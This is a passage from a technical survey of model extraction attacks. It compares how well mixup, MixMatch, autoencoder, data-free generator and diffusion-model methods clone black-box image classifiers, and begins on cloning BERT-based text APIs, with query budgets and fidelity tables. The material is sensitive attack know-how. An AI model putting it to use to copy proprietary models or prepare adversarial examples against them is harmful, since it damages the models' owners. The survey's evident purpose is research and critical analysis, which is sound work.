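| Places365 | 80,000 | 480,000 | 53.69 | 49.01 | 45.71 | 38.18 |

Active Mixup beats perturbation on all four datasets, including by 34 points on CIFAR-10. It nearly matches on MNIST the accuracy of training on all the real images, but falls 5.4 points short on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 points short on Fashion-MNIST. A data-free method reached 69.56% on CIFAR-10 against a target of similar accuracy, but needed more than two million queries.

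These accuracy figures set only loose limits on fidelity. If the target is right on 83.07% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the clone on 74.60%, both must be right on at least 57.7%, and they must disagree on at least 8.5%. Fidelity could therefore be anywhere from 57.7% to 91.5%.

### Trading real images for blends

Wang and colleagues then varied the numbers of seeds and blends on CIFAR-10, using a stronger target with 93.31% accuracy. The clone's accuracy, in per cent, was:

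| Blends | 500 seeds | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.72 | 56.87 | 68.09 | 76.59 | 83.61 | 86.89 |
| 10,000 | 73.60 | 77.27 | 81.27 | 83.27 | 86.56 | 88.79 |
| 20,000 | 77.44 | 81.18 | 84.19 | 86.29 | 88.07 | 89.01 |
| 40,000 | 82.28 | 84.25 | 86.06 | 87.71 | 89.00 | 90.49 |
| 80,000 | 85.18 | 86.53 | 87.89 | 88.71 | 89.61 | 90.96 |
| 160,000 | 86.56 | 88.94 | 89.42 | 90.26 | 90.87 | 91.51 |

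With 500 real images, training on 40,000 blends of pairs of them raises the clone's accuracy from 44.72% to 82.28%. The target model's outputs on these blends therefore help the clone classify real images, even though the blends are meaningless.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a copier can halve the number of real images and make up for it by doubling the number of blends. Accuracy is 86.56% with 8,000 real images and 10,000 blends, 86.29% with 4,000 and 20,000, 86.06% with 2,000 and 40,000, and still 86.56% with 500 and 160,000. The pattern is only approximate, since going from 4,000 real images and 10,000 blends to 500 and 80,000 raises accuracy by almost two points.

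Under this rule, replacing each real image takes more blends as the seed set shrinks. Halving the set from 8,000 images to 4,000 requires 10,000 more blends, or 2.5 for each real image removed, while halving it from 1,000 to 500 requires 80,000 more, or 160 for each.

The last step also conflicts with the method's own rule. The 160,000 blends can't all come from different pairs, because 500 seeds form only 124,750. With 100 seeds, the number used in many of the perturbation experiments, the limit would be 4,950 blends.

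Additional blends compensate less well for fewer seeds on Places365. Accuracy falls from 43.52% with 80,000 seeds and 100,000 blends to 42.86% with 40,000 seeds and 200,000 blends, and to 41.94% with 20,000 seeds and 400,000 blends. This is a loss of 1.6 points in a set of results that spans only five points.

### Random choice and plain uncertainty sampling

To test the selection rule, Wang and colleagues started from 500 CIFAR-10 images and added 10,000 blends in each of ten rounds. They compared Active Mixup with two baselines. Random selection also used one blend per pair, but always at λ = 0.5. Uncertainty sampling ranked single images by C₁. On Places365, they started from 20,000 images and added 50,000 blends in each of six rounds.

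Active Mixup outperformed random selection throughout on both datasets. Plain uncertainty sampling generally did worse than random selection because it chose so many near-duplicates. The clone's uncertainty was therefore useful only when combined with a rule that kept the queries from being too similar.

The size of the advantage over random choice is less certain. Wang and colleagues report that Active Mixup needs about half as many queries, because 40,000 chosen blends gave 84.2%, close to the 85.18% from 80,000 random ones. But their main table gives exactly 85.18% for 80,000 blends chosen by confidence in a single round. They also compare 80,000 chosen blends with 160,000 random ones, although there are fewer than 160,000 available pairs. The "random" figures may therefore come from single-round selection. If so, the saving comes from updating the clone between rounds, and only the plotted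 curves show the advantage over random choice.

### Seeds from another domain

Wang and colleagues also tried to copy the CIFAR-10 target with 2,000 seeds from CIFAR-100, after removing images that belonged to any CIFAR-10 class. The target still sorts every blend into one of its own ten classes, so the clone can learn about cats from blends that contain none. Accuracy was:

| Blends | CIFAR-10 seeds | CIFAR-100 seeds | Difference in points |
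|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 81.27% | 64.10% | 17.2 |
| 20,000 | 84.19% | 71.39% | 12.8 |
| 40,000 | 86.06% | 77.89% | 8.2 |
| 80,000 | 87.89% | 83.03% | 4.9 |

They describe the two clones' performance with 80,000 blends as about the same, but the figures don't support this. The clone from CIFAR-100 seeds makes 40% more errors than the other, and its accuracy is 10.3 points below the target's, compared with 5.4 points for the other clone. It also does worse than a clone trained with CIFAR-10 seeds and a quarter as many blends.

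Using more seeds doesn't make up for the difference either. With 40,000 blends, 500 CIFAR-10 images gave 82.28%, while 2,000 CIFAR-100 images gave 77.89%. The gap narrows with every increase in the budget, so it might narrow further beyond 80,000 blends. A score of 83% is high for a clone whose seeds include none of the target's classes.

### Accuracy and fidelity under mixup

Mixup can make a clone more accurate without making it agree much more with the target. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured both accuracy and agreement on CIFAR-100. Their target combined five networks, and the clone was a single network of the same type. Mixup and images from a generative model gave the most accurate clones. The clone that agreed most with the target was trained using mixup with a temperature of 4.

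Temperature softens the target's probabilities by dividing the network's raw scores by a number, here 4, before converting them into probabilities. An answer of 0.98 and 0.02 becomes about 0.73 and 0.27, so the less likely class has more influence on the clone's training. A copier who receives soft labels can get the same result by raising each probability to the power 1/4 and rescaling the results to sum to 1, but this has no effect on hard labels.

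Even simple crops and flips did surprisingly well at this temperature, so the good results weren't all due to mixup. Stanton and colleagues generally found large differences between the clone's predictions and the target's, even when the two models had the same architecture.

They also suggest a check on fidelity scores, because two models can agree often just because both are usually right. They train a second clone on the answers of a different target and measure how often it agrees with the first target. If it agrees as often as the first clone does, the first clone has learned the task without learning anything particular to its target.

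*Knowledge distillation* (2021) treats distillation as matching two functions. It recommends giving the clone and the target exactly the same strongly altered images and training for a very long time. Under these conditions, the clone eventually reached the target's accuracy on every dataset tested. Stanton and colleagues tried similar measures and also improved accuracy, but the clone's predictions still differed greatly from the target's.

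This recipe requires many queries because the copier must query the target for every new blend. With 2,000 seeds and a new blend for each seed in each of 1,000 passes through the data, the copier would need two million queries. Active Mixup avoids this by storing the target's answers and reusing them.

### MixMatch

Another way to save queries is to blend the images without sending the blends to the target. *MixMatch* (2019) does this for semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled samples and many unlabelled ones. *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023) describes how it works in extraction:

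1. The copier sends a few real images to the target and records the labels.
2. The copier makes several altered versions of each unlabelled image, and the clone's predictions on them supply a confident guess at its label.
3. Mixup blends the labelled and unlabelled images, along with their real and guessed labels.
4. The clone trains on the blends, with separate losses for the labelled and unlabelled parts.

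The blends cost no queries, but their labels are guesses again, so manifold intrusion is possible.

Jagielski and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of small colour images of digits. They compared it with ordinary training on the queried images alone. Fidelity, in per cent, was:

| Dataset | Method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Ordinary | 79.48 | 89.87 | 94.71 |
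| SVHN | MixMatch | 96.38 | 97.45 | 97.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 53.61 | 73.96 | 87.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.79 | 91.39 | 93.99 |

With 250 queries, MixMatch does better than ordinary training with 4,000. But the attacker also had every image in the target's training set, without the labels (73,257 images for SVHN and 50,000 for CIFAR-10), so we can infer little from this result about an attacker who has only 250 images.

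*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) used fewer images. With 8,000 queries and another 8,000 unlabelled images, MixMatch reached 92.2% fidelity on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training with 9,000 real queries reached 66.0%, and Jacobian-based perturbation from 150 seeds reached 31.1%. Part of the gap between MixMatch and ordinary training probably comes from differences in training, because Jagielski and colleagues got 87.37% from ordinary training with fewer than half as many queries. Dziedzic and colleagues also caution that an attacker may not be able to collect the unlabelled images.

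The advantage was much smaller in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023), a study of commercial services. On one service that classifies facial expressions, MixMatch improved fidelity by an average of 1.1 points on one dataset and 1.4 on another. It helped more on a second service, especially with few queries. The table also gives adversarial fidelity, which is agreement on adversarial examples. All figures are percentages.

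| Queries | Fidelity, ordinary | Fidelity, MixMatch | Adversarial fidelity, ordinary | Adversarial fidelity, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 41.41 | 49.73 | 18.16 | 16.62 |
| 512 | 48.09 | 55.39 | 16.49 | 16.05 |
| 1,024 | 53.84 | 59.20 | 17.26 | 16.07 |
| 2,048 | 59.66 | 62.32 | 18.59 | 15.70 |

Liang and colleagues suggest that the gains are smaller than in the earlier work by Jagielski and colleagues partly because that work used a one-layer network. This is a mistake, since it used a deep network. The supply of unlabelled images may be a better explanation. Liang and colleagues paired each labelled batch with an unlabelled batch of the same size, and their datasets were smaller than those Jagielski and colleagues used.

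They also tested active learning, picking real images spread out across the clone's internal representation. On one dataset the effect was small, from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.8, and on another it lowered fidelity at every budget. They suspect that the early clone is too weak to guide the selection well and that most of the budget is gone by the time it improves. Dziedzic and colleagues also found that active learning had a negligible effect when combined with MixMatch. Active Mixup's better result comes from a different task, choosing among millions of synthetic images, many nearly identical.

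The fall in adversarial fidelity matters to anyone using the clone to prepare attacks. Liang and colleagues attribute it to interpolation, which smooths the clone's decision boundary and so leaves out sharp bends in the target's. The evidence is weak because it comes from one service and one dataset, and only the drop at 2,048 queries is clearly larger than the variation between runs. MixMatch also guesses labels and alters images, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of interpolation.

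Adversarial fidelity is hard to achieve even with the target's own training data. When Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on the same Fashion-MNIST images as the target, the copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images but only 67.1% of adversarial examples.

Active Mixup may not have the same weakness. MixMatch trains the clone to change its output gradually between two images, whether or not the target's output changes gradually. Active Mixup queries the target on interpolated images, so if the target's output jumps from hockey arena to baseball field, the clone can learn the jump. Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their experiments don't test this.

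## Sampling new images from generative models

Mixup can only average images the copier already has, so mixing two cat photos gives two faint cats. A generative model learns what its training images have in common and produces new ones, so it could draw one solid cat in a new position. A copier can train such a model on the seeds, train one against the target without any real images, or download one already trained on images from the web.

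### An autoencoder trained on the seeds

*Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* adds a generative model to mixup in a method called FS-BBT (few samples and black-box teacher). The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image and its label into a latent vector, a short list of numbers. The decoder turns a latent vector and a label back into an image. FS-BBT uses a latent vector of only two numbers, so the encoder might reduce a photograph of a horse to (0.4, −1.2), and the decoder has to redraw it from those numbers and the label "horse".

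The two networks train together to maximise:

E[log P(x | z, y)] − KL(Q(z | x, y), P(z | y))

- x is a seed image, y is the target's hard label for it, and z is the latent vector.
- The first term rises as the decoder rebuilds the image more accurately.
- Q is the distribution of latent vectors that the encoder gives for the image. P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the second term penalises the encoder for straying from P.

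Because of the second term, the copier can later draw a random vector from P, choose a label and get a plausible image from the decoder. FS-BBT uses this to replace the least useful blends:

1. Send the seeds to the target, record its hard labels and train the autoencoder.
2. Blend random pairs of seeds, drawing each weight λ from a beta distribution.
3. Discard every blend whose λ is within 0.05 of 0 or 1, since it nearly duplicates a seed.
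4. Replace each discarded blend with an image from the decoder. Draw half of the latent vectors from the normal distribution and half from a uniform distribution between −3 and 3 in each dimension, with equal numbers for each class.
5. Ask the target for soft labels on all the images and train the clone once.

If λ were uniform, step 3 would remove a tenth of the blends, so 4,000 of 40,000 synthetic images would come from the decoder. Unlike Active Mixup, the method doesn't score millions of candidates or retrain the clone in rounds.

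The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "seeds only" clones learned only from the target's outputs on the real images. The smaller clone has half as many channels per layer as the target on the first two datasets, and half as many filters on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Seeds | Synthetic images | Target | Seeds only | Active Mixup | FS-BBT, smaller clone | FS-BBT, target's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
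| MNIST | 2,000 | 24,000 | 99.18 | 95.99 | 98.74 | 98.42 | 98.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,000 | 48,000 | 90.15 | 83.87 | 80.90 | 84.73 | 86.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 84.07 | 58.96 | 74.60 | 74.10 | 76.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 69.08 | 36.79 | 53.41 | 56.28 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000 | 50,000 | 52.02 | 35.81 | 40.01 | 43.29 | – |

On Fashion-MNIST, FS-BBT scores higher than Active Mixup (84.73% vs. 80.90%), even with the smaller clone. The generator explains little of this gap. A clone trained on the 2,000 seeds alone scored 83.87%, so the 48,000 synthetic images added less than one point. Most of the difference must come from how the two groups trained their models, since the Active Mixup scores for the first three datasets come from Wang and colleagues' paper.

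The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet results are better evidence because the FS-BBT paper compares both methods against the same target. FS-BBT was ahead by about three points on each dataset.

### What a small generator can add

On CIFAR-10, the same researchers trained clones on each type of synthetic image separately and in combination:

| Synthetic images | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.96% |
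| Blends | 71.67% |
| Decoder, normal | 70.26% |
| Decoder, uniform | 69.42% |
| Decoder, both | 70.63% |
| Blends and decoder, normal | 72.60% |
| Blends and decoder, uniform | 73.25% |
| All three | 74.10% |

Blends alone account for 12.7 of the 15.1 points gained, and the decoder's images add the other 2.4. On their own, the decoder's images are almost as useful as blends.

The decoder learned only from the seeds, so its images can't contain any information about horses that the seeds lack. All the new information comes from the target's outputs, and the decoder only supplies different inputs with which to query it. The decoder takes two latent numbers and one of ten labels, so every image it can make lies on one of ten curved surfaces in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Unlike blends of the seeds, these images can fall outside the seeds' convex hull, but each class can vary in only two ways.

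*Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* overstates the difference between images from uniform and normal latent vectors when it describes the uniform ones as out-of-distribution and expects them to cover unseen images better. The uniform vectors are drawn from the square from −3 to 3, which contains 99.5% of normally distributed vectors, so both halves come from essentially the same surfaces. The uniform half samples the outer parts more often, with 65% of its vectors more than two units from the centre, compared with 14% of the normal half. In the table, the uniform images are slightly worse than the normal ones when used alone and slightly better when added to blends. They may overlap less with what the blends already cover, though the differences are under one point.

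Accuracy stays roughly level for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.10 and falls slightly above that. Raising the threshold replaces more of the lightly mixed blends with decoder images, so this pattern may arise because decoder images are better than near-copies of the seeds but worse than ordinary blends. This is more likely than the paper's explanation, that heavily mixed blends are too cluttered for the target to label, because raising the threshold doesn't add any heavily mixed blends.

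### Generators trained against the target

A copier with no seeds can train a generator using only the target's outputs. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) first measured how much accuracy a clone loses when the copier queries the target with the wrong kind of image. Their CIFAR-10 target was 95.5% accurate. Querying it with CIFAR-100 photographs produced a clone with 93.5% accuracy, but SVHN house numbers gave at most 66.6% and MNIST digits 37.2%.

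A target trained on SVHN was far easier to copy. Even random noise queries produced a clone with over 84% accuracy, although noise had failed in Papernot and colleagues' early experiments, which used hard labels. Truong and colleagues suggest that recognising digits is simple enough to learn from meaningless inputs. How realistic queries need to be therefore seems to depend on the task.

Their method trains a generator G and a clone C in competition. G turns a vector of random numbers, z, into an image. C learns to match the target T on that image, while G learns to make images on which the two disagree:

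min over C, max over G: E[L(T(G(z)), C(G(z)))]

The disagreement L is the sum over all classes of the absolute difference between the two models' raw scores. Truong and colleagues also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but its gradient shrinks as the clone approaches the target, which leaves the generator with little to learn from. Using it instead of L lowered the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 76.7%.

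The copier sees probabilities instead of raw scores, but can nearly recover the scores by taking the natural logarithms of the probabilities and subtracting their mean. This works because the raw scores in the tested networks average almost exactly zero. For example, if the scores are 2, 0 and −2, the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and their logarithms are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Subtracting the mean, −2.14, gives 2, 0 and −2 again.

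Training the generator also requires knowing how a change to an image would change the disagreement. Since the copier can't compute gradients inside the target, Truong and colleagues estimate them:

1. Query the target with the image.
2. Add a tiny change in a random direction and query again.
3. If the disagreement rose, move the generator's output in that direction. If it fell, move the opposite way.

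One random direction gives little information about the true gradient, but it is enough if the sign is right. When the researchers flipped the sign at random half the time, the clone never exceeded 20% accuracy. Using ten directions gives a better estimate but leaves only 31% of the queries for training the clone, compared with 71% when using one. To reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the attack needed about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten.

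The final clones reached 95.2% accuracy on SVHN with 2 million queries and 88.1% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million. These budgets exclude the queries spent choosing training settings, and Truong and colleagues say accuracy can be sensitive to those settings.

Estimating gradients this way doesn't work with hard labels, because a tiny change almost never alters the predicted class. DisGUIDE, a later method described in *MisGUIDE* (2024), trains two clones and a generator that produces images on which they disagree. The generator is trained to increase the standard deviation between the clones' predicted probabilities, which is 0.2 if one clone gives a class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5. At least one of the clones must differ from the target on such an image, so training on the target's label will correct it. The copier can compute everything needed to train the generator from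 the clones, so it queries the target only for labels. However, the generator gets no reward for images on which both clones make the same mistake.

### Collapse and diversity losses

Neither kind of disagreement rewards variety. Once the generator finds an image that scores well, it can produce almost the same image for every random vector, a failure called mode collapse. *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* (2020) describes a generator trained to make images that the target would classify confidently. It drew realistic cars, but all of them were red. The suggested cause is that a single confident prediction brings the loss close to zero, so further training does little to change what the generator produces.

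The usual remedy is a second term in the generator's loss that rewards a mixture of classes. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024), which calls diversity the most important factor in these attacks, and DisGUIDE both use the entropy of the clone's average prediction. Suppose the generator makes two images, and the clone is certain that one is a cat and the other a dog. The average prediction is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.69. If the clone is certain that both are cats, the average is 1 for cat and 0 for dog, and the entropy is zero. Training the generator on this term also requires gradients, so the copier computes the term on the clone, as *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) explains.

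This measure can give the maximum score to images with no diversity. If the clone assigns probabilities of 0.5 to cat and 0.5 to dog for each of two identical images, their average prediction is also 0.5 and 0.5. Even when the measure works as intended and balances the classes, images within a class can still be too similar. For example, every car could be red.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SCME*, address the second problem by distinguishing variety between classes from variety within a class. For the latter, they compare the clone's internal representations of the images in a batch:

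L_intra = log Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

Here zᵢ is the clone's representation of image i, and sim measures how similar two representations are. With cosine similarity, an identical pair contributes e¹ (about 2.72) and an unrelated pair contributes e⁰ (1). Reducing the loss therefore pushes the images apart, whether or not they share a class.

To encourage variety between classes, their printed formula adds up the entropy of the clone's prediction for each image separately. This rewards the generator for ambiguous images and does nothing to balance the classes, so it leaves the loophole fully open. Still, their results suggest the classes did spread out in practice. They generated 10,000 images with SCME and 10,000 with an earlier method, EBFA, and classified them all with a CIFAR-10 model. The model labeled most of EBFA's images "deer", while SCME's were spread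 more evenly across the classes.

SCME then blends random pairs of generated images and sends the blends to the target, to get closer to its decision boundary. Liu and colleagues measured closeness by the gap between the target's two highest probabilities. Blending reduced the average gap from 0.95 to 0.87, but the target is still very confident about most of the blends, so they can't lie very close to its boundary.

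The budgets were much smaller than Truong and colleagues', at 20,000 queries for MNIST, 100,000 for each of the two CIFAR datasets and 250,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. Liu and colleagues mainly report how often adversarial examples made with the clone fool the target. On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, 91% to 92% of SCME's examples caused some mistake, compared with 84% to 87% of EBFA's. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, SCME succeeded only 14% to 17% of the time. On MNIST, it succeeded about 10% of the time, and EBFA did better with two of the three ways of making the examples. The clones evidently help cause mistakes, but these scores don't measure how closely the clones agree with their targets on ordinary images.

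Another way to get variety is to train several generators. *CaBaGe* (2024) does this so that each can specialise in part of the data. It fills every batch of queries with an equal number of images from each generator.

### Unstable training

The generator changes throughout the attack, so the kind of image the clone learns from keeps changing too. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, ran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 and found that the clone's accuracy fluctuated. It was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker with no real images cannot tell which version of the clone to keep.

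Even with a small seed set, a copier could hold back 100 real images, use only 100 queries to get the target's labels for them, and check every version of the clone against those labels. At around 74% agreement, the standard error of such a check is about 4.4 points, which is small enough to reveal a difference of 23 points.

Nguyen and colleagues instead make the generator change more slowly. Each round of their method, MetaDFME, has four steps:

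1. Copy the generator and train the copy for two steps, so that it finds images on which the current clones disagree.
2. Move the original's weights part of the way towards the copy's, using θ ← θ + ε(θ̂ − θ). With ε = 0.1, a weight of 1.0 whose copy has reached 2.0 becomes 1.1.
3. Query the target with images from the copy and train the clones on its answers.
4. Train the clones again on some stored images and answers from earlier rounds.

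The original generator should thus retain whatever useful images have in common across rounds, while the copy adapts to the current clones. Final accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Dataset | Target | Truong and colleagues' method | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.06 | 55.77 | 79.96 | 90.26 |
| SVHN | 96.48 | 86.25 | 95.40 | 95.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.55 | 59.09 | 81.82 | 85.24 |
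| CIFAR-100 | 77.28 | 24.26 | 50.21 | 56.42 |

DisGUIDE and MetaDFME used 1.2 million queries on MNIST, 2 million on SVHN and 10 million on each CIFAR dataset, all with hard labels. Truong and colleagues' method used two to three times as many, with soft labels. MetaDFME was also more stable than DisGUIDE in the second quarter of the CIFAR-10 attack. Its clone's accuracy averaged 76.37%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.46 points, while DisGUIDE's averaged 61.20%, with ±2.01. In the first quarter, though, MetaDFME's interval was wider.

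The older method reached 88.1% on CIFAR-10 in Truong and colleagues' experiments but only 59.09% in Nguyen and colleagues', with 10 million more queries, so results from different papers in this field should be compared with caution. One possible reason for the gap is that Nguyen and colleagues did not scale the target's data to the generator's range of pixel values, because they reasoned that an attacker would rarely know the right range.

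### Pretrained diffusion models

A generator that starts from random weights produces noise for its first queries. An attacker can avoid this by downloading a pretrained diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise from images. The model creates a new image by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time, usually following a text prompt. It was trained on a vast number of captioned images, so it contains information that neither the seed images nor the target model can provide.

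Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, use such a model, Stable Diffusion, without any real images:

1. Give it prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by a class name, and make 200,000 images for each dataset.
2. Shrink the images to the target's input size and train a clone on them, using the class names as labels. This takes no queries.
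3. Pick an equal number of images from each class, query the target once with each and continue training the clone on its answers.

The table shows their results with one target architecture. Accuracy is in per cent, and the first four datasets are small subsets of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Queries | Target | Clone, hard labels | Clone, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageSquawk | 30 | 92.47 | 73.64 | 83.6 |
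| ImageYellow | 50 | 90.82 | 64.14 | 82.4 |
| ImageFruit | 130 | 78.52 | 62.36 | 70.8 |
| ImageNette | 1,000 | 92.26 | 69.97 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.92 | 81.51 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 79.89 | 60.51 | 72.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200,000 | 64.55 | 45.97 | 58.5 |

With the same budgets, Truong and colleagues' method and DisGUIDE did little better than random guessing. But neither had a pretrained generator or the class names, so this isn't the like-for-like comparison that Oliynyk and colleagues call for.

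Most of the accuracy comes from step 2, before any queries are sent to the target. On CIFAR-10, the clone scored 80.6% without queries, and 5,000 hard labels added less than one point. (Shi and colleagues also give 87% for 5,000 queries in their text, which conflicts with their table.) The queries matter more on CIFAR-100, where the clone started at 45.5%. When the researchers skipped step 2 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 47.9%.

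A clone that is 80.6% accurate without querying its target has learned to classify photographs, but it can't have learned anything specific to that target. Shi and colleagues don't report fidelity. Stanton and colleagues suggest comparing the clone with a second clone of a different target, which would show how much the queries contributed. This check would be especially useful for ImageSquawk, where switching from 30 hard labels to 30 soft ones supposedly raised accuracy by ten points, a surprisingly large effect for so few answers.

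These prompts also rely on the class name being enough to describe an image. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead develops prompts from seed images, without class names or hand-written descriptions. For example, for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with classes such as pasture, river and annual crop, each prompt starts from a real image of the class. A copier with very few seeds can thus use them to steer a diffusion model towards the target's subject.

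### Searching the latent space with DiMEx

Shi and colleagues choose their queries evenly across classes, without considering which ones would be most informative. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, search for images about which the target is uncertain. They also use Stable Diffusion and leave its weights unchanged. It makes each image from a latent array of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, or 16,384 in total, which is too many to search directly. DiMEx therefore searches a much shorter vector θ and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix A to get the full latent array:

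1. Pick the θ that looks most promising, based on a statistical model of the results so far (a Gaussian process).
2. Compute z = Aθ and make several slightly altered copies of z.
3. Turn each copy into an image and send it to the target.
4. Calculate the entropy of the target's answer and update the statistical model.
5. When the budget runs out, train the clone on all the images and answers.

The altered copies should help the clone learn how the target's output changes around an uncertain point. But they use several queries on similar images, which reduces diversity. Because each θ depends on earlier answers, successive queries tend to drift in one direction, and Thesia and Suthar propose a detector for this drift.

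They measured fidelity with hard labels, and it is given here in per cent. Knockoff Nets is an older method that queries the target with real photographs from an unrelated collection. "GAN" stands for generative adversarial network and refers here to Truong and colleagues' method.

| Dataset | Method | 2,000 queries | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | DiMEx | 52.1 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| SVHN | GAN | 35.6 | 75.2 | 94.1 |
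| SVHN | Knockoff Nets | 45.2 | 68.4 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | DiMEx | 41.5 | 68.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 25.1 | 62.3 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 35.4 | 55.2 | 79.2 |
| Traffic signs | DiMEx | 55.4 | 86.3 | 96.1 |
| Traffic signs | GAN | 38.2 | 82.1 | 97.2 |
| Traffic signs | Knockoff Nets | 42.1 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | DiMEx | 20.0 | 45.0 | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | GAN | 5.0 | 18.0 | 40.0 |
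| CIFAR-100 | Knockoff Nets | 15.0 | 35.0 | 55.0 |

DiMEx is clearly ahead at 2,000 queries, but by 100,000 the GAN is ahead on every dataset in the table except CIFAR-100. Outside knowledge helps most at the start, before a generator trained from scratch has learned to make useful images.

These results are hard to trust. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, so its entropy is always zero, and the search in step 4 would have nothing to maximise. The copier would need another signal, such as how often the labels differ among the altered copies, but the algorithm doesn't include one. With soft labels, where the search can work as described, DiMEx scored 58.3% on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 queries.

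The GAN's scores are also far higher than in other papers, given the number of queries. On CIFAR-10, Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% fidelity with 100,000 hard labels. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries with soft labels to get 85% accuracy, and their method can't estimate gradients from hard labels. The targets in DiMEx started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may explain part of the hundredfold difference in queries, but probably not all of it.

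### Overlap with the test images

Both diffusion papers call their attacks data-free because the copier holds no real images. But the diffusion model was trained on images from the web, which is also the source of the photographs in CIFAR and ImageNet, so its training data may include some of the images used to test the clone, or near-copies of them. Neither paper reports checking for this. Work cited by Thesia and Suthar shows that diffusion models can reproduce images from their training data, so some of the synthetic queries could closely resemble test images.

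The effect on the scores is unknown. It matters most for Shi and colleagues' results, because their clones get most of their accuracy from the generated images. Testing on photographs taken after the diffusion model's training ended would remove the problem.

These datasets favour the diffusion model even if none of their images were in its training data. That data almost certainly included many other pictures of horses, ships and birds, but it may have included few images like gallbladder ultrasounds or a manufacturer's private inspection photographs. Models trained on such specialised data are the hardest to copy by other means, and neither paper tests a dataset of this kind.

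### The cost in queries

The table compares CIFAR-10 attacks on targets with similar accuracy. The query counts include the seeds.

| Method | Real images | Queries | Labels | Target accuracy | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | 0 | 20,000,000 | Soft | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| MetaDFME | 0 | 10,000,000 | Hard | 95.55% | 85.24% |
| Active Mixup | 500 | 40,500 | Soft | 93.31% | 82.28% |
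| Active Mixup | 2,000 | 42,000 | Soft | 93.31% | 86.06% |
| Shi and colleagues | 0 | 5,000 | Hard | 93.92% | 81.51% |
| Shi and colleagues | 0 | 5,000 | Soft | 93.9% | 88.8% |

Starting with a few real images takes far fewer queries than training a generator from scratch. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy, while Active Mixup reached 85.18% with 500 seeds and 80,000 blends, about 125 times fewer queries. *Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* compares FS-BBT with a data-free method that also treats the target as a black box. On CIFAR-10, FS-BBT scored 76.17% using 2,000 seeds, and the data-free method scored 59.46%.

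Pretrained diffusion models appear to need even fewer queries, but only because the clone learns the task before the queries begin. Without that earlier training, Shi and colleagues' clone reached 47.9% accuracy with 5,000 generated images. Wang and colleagues' clones scored 44.72% when trained on 500 real images and 56.87% with 1,000. The 5,000 generated images were therefore about as effective as 500 to 1,000 real photographs, although Wang and colleagues had the advantage of soft labels.

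## Writing new text queries from a few examples

A copier can average the pixels of two photographs to make a new query for an image classifier, but can't combine two sentences this way. Language models convert each word into a vector, and those vectors can be averaged, but there may be no word that matches the result. For example, if "good" is (1, 0) and "bad" is (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5). If the target accepts only text, the copier would have to send the nearest word, which might just be "good" or "bad" again. Sentences also differ in length, so their words don't pair up as pixels do. A copier could still average vectors inside the clone, much as MixMatch blends images without querying the target, but would then have to guess the labels.

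*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) reports limited success in searching for informative queries with HotFlip, an algorithm that uses gradients to choose which words to swap. Attacks on text models therefore usually send whole new texts. The attacker can assemble them from random words, pick them from a public collection or have a language model write them.

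### Random words

Krishna and colleagues copied models built on BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large amount of text and released for others to adapt. Their clones also started from BERT and so already had a general knowledge of English. The copier had no real samples of the task.

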